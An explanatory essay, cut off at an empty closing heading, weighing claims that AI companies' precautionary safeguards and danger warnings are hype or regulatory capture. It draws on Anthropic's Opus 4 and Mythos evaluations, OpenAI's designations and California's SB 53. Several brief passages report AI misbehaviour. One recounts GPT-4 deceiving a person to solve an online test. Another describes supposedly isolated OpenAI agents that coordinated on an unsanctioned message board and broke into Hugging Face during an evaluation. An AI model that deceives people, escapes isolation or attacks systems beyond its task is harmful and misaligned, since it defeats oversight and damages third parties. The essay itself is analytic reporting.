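# Critics who call precautionary AI safeguards hype, marketing or regulatory strategy

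## What precautionary activation is and what its critics claim

In precautionary activation, a company that builds large AI models applies stronger safeguards to a model because it cannot rule out that the model needs them, even though it has not established that the model does. The central case dates from 22 May 2025, when the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had never activated before. These protections are meant to stop people with little training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing the model. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required them.

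Critics have described this announcement, and later ones by Anthropic and OpenAI, as advertising, lobbying for favourable rules, or a diversion from harms that AI already causes. Judging these criticisms requires knowing what the companies claimed, which was often less than the press reported.

### The rule behind the decision

Anthropic governs its releases with a voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. The policy sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. The threshold that mattered for Opus 4 is called CBRN-3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force that May, defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as an undergraduate science degree) to obtain and deploy CBRN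 weapons.

Under this policy the burden of proof lies on the claim that a model is safe, so Anthropic's staff must show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. To do this, they must identify the likely routes to misuse, test a copy of the model without its safety training, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the ability, and estimate how much better the model might do by the next round of tests. If the case fails, the company "will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic began requiring an affirmative case of this kind in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), so it did not invent the rule for the launch of Opus 4. But Anthropic's own chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, decide whether the case succeeds.

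Anthropic also had reasons for the activation beyond the rule. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to put the stronger protections on its next flagship model even if it did not find them necessary. It wanted the protections working before it needed them, and it expected the first attempt to have faults. This gives some support to critics who think Anthropic was keen to reach ASL-3, but a cautious engineer would do the same with any system that people may soon have to depend on.

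The most visible new safeguards were classifiers, separate language models that monitor what users type and what Claude writes, and block a narrow class of weapons-related material as it appears. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold concerns all CBRN weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting techniques that reliably defeat a model's restrictions across many questions. It focused on these because a weapons project needs long, repeated help and gains little from a single fact. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to report such jailbreaks, and offered vetted organisations exemptions from some of the filtering.

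Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect Opus 4's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model. An employee who wants access to the weights now needs a second person's approval. Another control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would have to move them slowly or set off an alarm. The controls are meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not a state that singles Anthropic out. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that Opus 4 fell below the threshold, but in July 2026 its policy still committed it to maintaining or improving them.

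### The evidence on Opus 4

The most informative test was a weapons-planning trial described in the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic's technical report accompanying the release. Groups of eight to ten outside contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% (±13 points), participants with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13), and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, averaged 42% (±11).

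Anthropic expresses such results as "uplift", the assisted score divided by the unassisted one. The uplift was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic's analysts had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was therefore within the acceptable range, and every participant had what the graders counted as critical failures. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out the danger.

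The trial's numbers help explain that judgement. If the ±13 points are a margin of error, the control group's true average could be anywhere from 12% to 38%, so a score of 63% could represent an uplift of more than fivefold or only about 1.7-fold. A trial of this size could not establish whether the model was above or below either threshold. It was also a written exercise, and Anthropic conceded that text-based trials are much weaker proxies for a real attack, which also requires materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

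Other tests were also inconclusive. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and noted that it substantially increased risk at certain steps toward a weapon, but also made errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score under 50% would clear a model and a score over 80% would count as evidence of danger. Opus 4, with five attempts at each, scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 did worse throughout, and Anthropic released it under the older ASL-2 protections. If the company had simply wanted an alarming label for the launch, it could have put it on both models.

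Most of these were "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability but not that it has one. Showing that a model has such an ability is harder and usually requires human trials, which few companies run. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and found that only Anthropic had reported one. Easier tests have lost much of their value. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the research group Epoch AI found that most published multiple-choice tests of this kind have saturated, with models scoring close to the maximum and well above human experts. Anthropic (2026) later admitted that because its models pass most of the quick tests, it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. It called this a "zone of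 ambiguity" and acknowledged that its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

### OpenAI's designations

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, with levels named "High" and "Critical". On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, its threshold for High. It reasoned that earlier models had been close to that threshold and that small improvements add up. The seven outside experts it consulted thought the model would substantially help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that novices would still lack practical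 skills and that the model's mistakes could delay even semi-experienced users by months. OpenAI used almost the same wording weeks later for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

Fortune (2025) dropped this qualification, reporting that the High classification meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had said it could not establish. Specialists read the document more closely. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence, but the post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* pointed out that OpenAI's claim that the product was safe now depended on its safeguards working, whereas before it could fall back on the model's lack of ability.

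OpenAI restricted internal work on its Astra model as a precaution before concluding that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day. By 1 September, the company had more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra meets the threshold because, in expert-led tests, it had broken out of a hardened browser and taken full control of a hardened operating system, using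 previously unknown flaws.

The same shift took longer for biological weapons. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic concluded in 2026 that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, meets its threshold for helping to make known types of weapons, but this doesn't establish whether Opus 4 ever met it.

### Three acts that critics run together

Much of the argument about these announcements conflates three kinds of claim. A company may add safeguards under uncertainty, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. It then claims only that its tests did not clear the model, and an outsider can dispute this by arguing that they should have. A company may instead withhold access because of an ability it says it has found, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That claim needs positive evidence, such as working attacks that other experts can examine. Executives also issue general warnings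 that AI could bring catastrophe. These warnings concern no particular model, and no system card could confirm or refute them.

The ASL-3 safeguards also differ from restricted access in their commercial effects. Opus 4 went on general sale on the day of the announcement, so the ASL-3 label gave nobody exclusive access, and the classifiers could only make the product refuse more. Restricted access can create scarcity, so it fits much better with the theory that presenting a model as dangerous helps sell it.

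In practice the acts are hard to tell apart, partly because the same people perform them. On the day Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "basically, our modeling suggests that this might be possible". *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article published the same day in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes the remark. The word "might" makes it technically consistent with the formal announcement, but a TIME reader was unlikely to guess that the company had not yet decided whether the model needed the safeguards.

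### The charges, and a different group of critics

A danger designation is a developer's public statement that a model is or may be dangerous enough to need special safeguards or restricted access. The hype charge is that these designations exaggerate the model's ability and so help to sell it. The capture charge is that companies use them to obtain regulation that favours them, such as rules that only large firms can afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has made this charge against Anthropic. The distraction charge is that talk of catastrophe draws attention and effort from harms AI already causes.

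These charges rest on different premises. The charge of hype assumes that the danger is overstated, but the charge of capture does not, since a company could use a real danger to burden its competitors. The charge of distraction requires neither exaggeration nor bad faith, because a sincere and accurate warning can still draw attention away from other concerns.

Other critics accuse the same companies of doing too little. In May 2025, Obsolete complained that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3, but had released Opus 4 without doing so in the detail it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company pointed out that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the next level. Anthropic's changelog confirms that it dropped the commitment in March 2025. It also shows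 that on 14 May, eight days before the release, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that novices are far more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through a stolen copy of the model. One reader of Obsolete wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise, given that it was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached the threshold.

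Such complaints have continued. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* used the company's own risk report to describe an eleven-month gap in the classifiers' coverage. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version of the scaling policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations by itself.

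These critics share the hype critics' distrust of Anthropic, but they think the danger is real, or may soon be, and that the company is too relaxed about it. Their findings do give the hype critics some support, since a company that loosens its safeguards raises doubts about how worried it ever was. But competitive pressure would also push a worried company to loosen its safeguards, so the findings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

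### Truth, benefit and motive

Whether a model is dangerous, whether its developer gains from saying so, and whether that gain is why it said so are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. A locksmith who tells a customer that the front door is easy to force may profit by selling a new lock, but the door may still be easy to force, and the customer can find out by watching someone try.

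Profit does bear on how much the company's word is worth. A statement is evidence to the extent that the speaker would be likelier to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that its maker would announce the danger nine times in ten if it were real. If the maker would raise a false alarm only one time in ten, the announcement should lift the observer's estimate to about 69%. If commercial temptation raises false alarms to six in ten, the estimate rises only to 27%. And if the maker would make the announcement just as often either way, the estimate stays at 20%. Self-interest can drain a statement of its value as evidence, but it does not turn the statement into evidence of the opposite. (The figures are invented; only the pattern matters.)

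A company's announcement is best judged by the evidence outsiders can check. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that unnamed actors had tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The broadcaster WDBO noted that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn. The timing is a reason to want details, but not to conclude that the attempts never happened. The trial results for Opus 4 deserve somewhat more weight than an unsupported claim because Anthropic published numbers that made the risk look less dramatic, including an uplift below its own acceptable limit. However, Anthropic designed and ran the trial itself.

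Motive is the hardest of the three to establish, since a company can issue the same press release out of sincere fear or to increase sales. Showing that a company profits from caution proves only that it had an incentive. To show motive, a critic needs cases in which caution and profit called for different actions, and evidence of which one the company chose.

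## The charge that danger warnings advertise the product

Critics who call danger warnings hype argue that a dangerous model must also be a very capable one, because the skills needed to break into a bank's network would also help to write the bank's software. Customers and investors pay for capability, and outsiders cannot check the claim of danger, since the developer controls access to the model and chooses which results to publish. The company therefore has good reason to exaggerate the danger, and critics conclude that it does.

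Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) applies this argument to system cards, which companies publish voluntarily. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included a much-repeated story about the model tricking a person into solving an online test for it, but left out the researchers' prompts and interventions. The article suggests that companies make their products sound frightening because this is "the best advertising money can't buy".

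The strength of this charge depends largely on whether outsiders are actually unable to check the warnings, and their opportunities to do so have varied considerably.

### The GPT-2 precedent

Critics most often cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a much smaller version first, then larger ones, and released the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later considered the fears misplaced.

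The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, went on to Anthropic. He thinks they have used the same strategy ever since: "Scare, hype, release."

The GPT-2 episode shows that some of Anthropic's future leaders once raised an alarm about a model that turned out to be fairly harmless, but it is weaker evidence that they did so to sell it. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, although it wanted investors, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. People who were wrong about GPT-2, which could not have broken into anything, may still be right about a far stronger model in 2026.

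### Mythos: withheld in April, on sale in June

The charge now rests mostly on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but declined to sell to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's skill at hacking. In tests, the model had found and exploited "zero-day" flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in it before attackers had similar tools. It called this Project Glasswing and backed it with up to $100 million in usage credits.

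The system card is less alarming than the coverage it received. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks from the model remained low, and explained in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. A company that only wanted to frighten people would probably have left both points out. But because the policy did not require withholding the model, Anthropic's executives made that decision at their own discretion, and discretionary decisions are the easiest for commercial motives to influence.

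Anthropic said at the launch that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the statement on his blog, thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, itself included, yet had strong enough safeguards.

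Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Glasswing's partners received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Fable cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 and that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares just over a week before. (A US export control order then took both new models offline for most of the rest of June.)

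### The objections and Anthropic's replies

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of critical software, made the most technical objection. Anthropic had given no false positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real, and had not compared the model with tools that security teams already use. Without that information, nobody can tell how many of the thousands of reported flaws are real, or whether the model was better than its predecessors or just the first to be run on so much code.

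In April, Marcus recommended Khlaaf's analysis in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* and guessed that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He also praised Anthropic's restraint and argued that governments should oversee releases because the public cannot tell a real concern from an advertisement. By June he was harsher, pointing out that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped. But Anthropic had kept the model from the public for those two months, so one would expect no disaster whether or not the model was dangerous.

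The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop building, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money. Anthropic says that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers. Newport replies that someone else's wrongdoing doesn't justify your own, which is a fair moral argument but does not bear on whether the warnings are true. His practical proposal is better. He would make the US government's voluntary pre-release testing mandatory and "call the bluff" of any company that boasts of its product's destructive potential. The tests would expose exaggeration and would be just as useful if the danger were real.

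Altman has dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". He runs Anthropic's closest competitor, so his word warrants as much skepticism as Anthropic's. That August, his own company restricted its Astra model on similar grounds.

Newport also asks why Anthropic could not have added Fable's guardrails in April. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company released Fable when it did because it had grown more confident in the guardrails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, without success. This only partly answers Newport, because the safeguards diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, and a filter that blunt does not obviously take two months to build.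 Even the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who defends Anthropic on most points in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, concedes that wide access with oversensitive guardrails would probably have been fine.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview to the public and presented a shortage as a precaution. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much per token as Fable, which suggests that it was expensive to run. When Fable came out, Anthropic planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, and to restore it when capacity allowed. But a company short of capacity can raise its prices or open a waiting list without claiming that its model is dangerous. Anthropic may well have held Mythos Preview back both as a precaution and because it lacked capacity.

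### What outside tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

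Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers the public evidence and separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend. A few of the scores also came from Anthropic. Still, the estimate is good evidence about exploit development, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe as a primary reason for restricting the model.

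The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch looked at 21 notable organisations and found that their recorded high-severity and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase could reflect the new model's abilities, but Anthropic had also just offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one.

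Mythos Preview faced a harder test with curl, a widely used program for transferring data, because its maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools. Only one of the model's five reports described a real vulnerability, which was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. Epoch counts the other four reports as false positives, while the researcher Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counts three false positives and an ordinary bug.

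Mozilla's results with its Firefox browser point the other way. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Wiblin roughly estimated that better search software and the new model each made a large difference. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

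Anthropic answered Khlaaf's first objection in May. By then its reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. Garrity later compared ratings for flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had assessed. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Severity was therefore measurably exaggerated, though the exaggeration came from the model's own ratings.

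### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them because they could help attackers exploit unfixed flaws. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how outsiders can check a description against its hash once the description is published. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding on the stated date, but not that the flaw was serious or that an older model would have missed it.

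Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and has kept his own tally since April to see whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites Garrity's count of 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers but still not marked fixed.

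The comparison with 37,966 is unfair, because that total includes everything the model flagged before anyone checked it. Anthropic (2026) says that by the same date 5,087 findings had been reported to maintainers and 629 of them, about 12%, had been patched. It is unclear why its dashboard shows 629 patches and its ledger 217, and Garrity had already complained of a similar mismatch in September. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own software.

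Even so, the launch promised to secure the world's most critical software, and seven months later few fixes had followed. People have to check each finding, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000. Anthropic has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to take them. Of 34 such reports that curl has published, Stenberg's team rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine.

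These figures count against the claim that Glasswing was making software safe, but they are little help in judging whether the model is dangerous. If flaws are quick to find and slow to fix, attackers benefit. VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. But Anthropic was reporting these flaws to the people who could fix them, so one would hope for a low number.

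### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The break-in hit a working company rather than a simulation, which removes some of the doubt that AISI's test had left. After it, nobody can reasonably claim that the danger of AI hacking is only a sales pitch. But it involved another company's models, working in large numbers, so it cannot show that Anthropic described Mythos Preview accurately in April. It also does not show why either company issues warnings. Restricting public access would not have prevented the break-in, because the developer itself was running the agents.

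### How much a warning is worth

In the invented case above, six in ten safe models drew false warnings, so a warning raised the chance that a model was dangerous only from 20% to 27%. Out of 1,000 models, 200 of them dangerous, the warnings would cover 180 dangerous models and 480 safe ones.

Now an outside laboratory tests the 660 models that came with warnings. Its test is positive for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so it flags 144 of the dangerous models and 48 of the safe ones. A model with both a warning and a positive test has a 75% chance of being dangerous. The test does nearly all the work here: a positive result with no information about warnings would already give 67%. (This assumes that the test's mistakes have nothing to do with the company's, which is less certain when the company supplies some of the scores.)

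The 60% rate of false alarms need not come from dishonesty. A company that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, will by design add them to many models that turn out not to need them. A precautionary designation is therefore weak evidence of danger even when the company is honest, and a critic who later shows that the model was safe has not shown that the company lied. This reasoning does not apply to Mythos Preview, where Anthropic claimed to have found a danger.

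### Are the safeguards a costly signal?

Some defenders of the companies point to the cost of safeguards. A costly signal is an act that is believable because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. The relevant cost is what remains after subtracting whatever the company gains.

By this standard, withholding Mythos Preview was a poor signal, because a company that thought its model harmless might have done the same. Anthropic gave up two months of general sales but received enormous publicity, and if it was short of computing power, it could not have made many of those sales anyway.

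Fable's safeguards are better evidence. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and the classifiers diverted a request in a little under 5% of sessions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology diversions by about 85%, so by the company's later judgement most of those diversions had been unnecessary. The classifiers also use computing power, which matters most when capacity is scarce.

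Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including that of business customers, to help it detect attacks. Business customers pushed back, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. In September the company introduced a system that it considers as protective of privacy as keeping no data, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Wrongly blocked questions and stored data annoy paying customers and bring little good press. A company that cared only about the label could have announced strict safeguards and quietly set them loosely.

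Some of the safeguards also protect Anthropic's business. One classifier screens for attempts to train competing models on Fable's answers. Another safeguard limited the use of Fable for developing advanced language models, and Anthropic at first did not tell users when it was applied. After a backlash, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, Fortune (2026) reported. A company might also accept the cost of real safeguards because it fears lawsuits, or because corporate buyers like suppliers with a reputation for caution.

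Even a very expensive signal could show only that a company believes its own warning. OpenAI's researchers may well have believed theirs about GPT-2.

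## The charge that danger warnings serve regulatory capture

A warning can also benefit a company without helping it sell anything, if it persuades lawmakers to pass rules that hurt the company less than its competitors. The charge of regulatory capture draws on an old idea in economics.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Established firms have to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracts, so they would rather have the state keep newcomers out. One of his examples was truck weight limits. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Preventing road damage does not explain the difference, because a truck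 does no extra damage by stopping at a second station.

Lobbying is an attempt to influence rules, while regulatory capture is a state in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or its leading firms, instead of the public. Companies routinely lobby, often against each other, and may want a rule that helps both themselves and everyone else. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his paper, and that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing it. To show capture, a critic therefore has to examine who bears the burden of a particular rule and who benefits from it.

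### What Sacks was answering

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he had given at a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) called today's AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said he was "deeply afraid". He made a milder policy request, that the public force AI companies to publish more about things that worry people, such as jobs, children's safety and misaligned systems.

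The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, quoted Clark's post about the speech and accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was damaging startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, backed Sacks. He accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to impose laws on the whole country, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

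Sacks was responding to a speech about the future of AI, and his complaint was about state laws. He did not mention ASL-3, which Anthropic had activated five months earlier, or the safeguards on any other model. Anyone who quotes his post against precautionary safeguards is applying it to a subject he did not discuss.

Anthropic's chief executive replied on 21 October without naming Sacks. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that the company would prefer a single federal standard but had backed a California law, SB 53, because Congress was moving too slowly. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, an exemption Anthropic had proposed in an early form. Amodei added that harming startups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers.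 This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic could want thousands of startups building products on Claude and still want very few training models to compete with it.

### Do the warnings move lawmakers?

Sacks's version of the charge has four premises: the danger is exaggerated, warnings about it persuade lawmakers to regulate, the resulting rules burden rivals more than they burden Anthropic, and Anthropic issues the warnings for that reason.

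Outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview and the break-in at Hugging Face have made it hard to argue that the danger of hacking is exaggerated, although Sacks wrote before both. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Regulatory capture does not require exaggeration, however, since the railways could point to real damage that trucks do to roads.

There is decent evidence that warnings influence lawmakers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. In California, Senator Scott Wiener's office argued for SB 53 partly by citing the AI companies' own reports of worrying jumps in capability.

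Still, "principally responsible" goes too far. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, got a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped SB 53. The state Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025) before Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September.

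### Who pays for SB 53

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, regularly send the state assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Brookings, a think tank, estimates about five to eight companies qualify.

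Amodei described the law as applying only to the very largest companies, which is not quite right, because any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report, whatever its revenue. A developer that already publishes the same information in its system cards meets this requirement.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) that startups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, has also warned that state bills aimed at the biggest developers could affect startups. But a16z recommended thresholds based on revenue, because thresholds based on computing power or training costs fail to separate small developers from large ones. SB 53 has a revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million. They also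 deleted a requirement for annual outside audits starting in 2030, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The law is therefore poorly suited to keeping out small competitors, if that was Anthropic's aim.

An exemption for small companies determines where their disadvantage begins but does not remove it, though, because they hope to grow. Suppose that complying costs $1 million a year whatever a company's size. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that has just reached $500 million a year, but about 0.014% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei answered Sacks. Relative to revenue, the smaller company's burden is 14 times as heavy. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), which would make the burden 130 times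 as heavy.

Even so, a cost of 0.2% of revenue is unlikely to drive a company out of a business in which training one model can cost far more than $1 million. If the rule cost $50 million, perhaps because of compulsory audits or long waits for approval, it would take 10% of the smaller company's revenue and 0.7% of the $7 billion company's. Both compliance costs are invented. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other rich incumbents, because newcomers cannot afford to comply. That is a serious objection to an expensive licensing system but a weak one to a disclosure law.

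An unequal burden is also not enough to prove capture. Kahn points out that big restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the rules make their customers better off.

### Is burdening rivals the aim?

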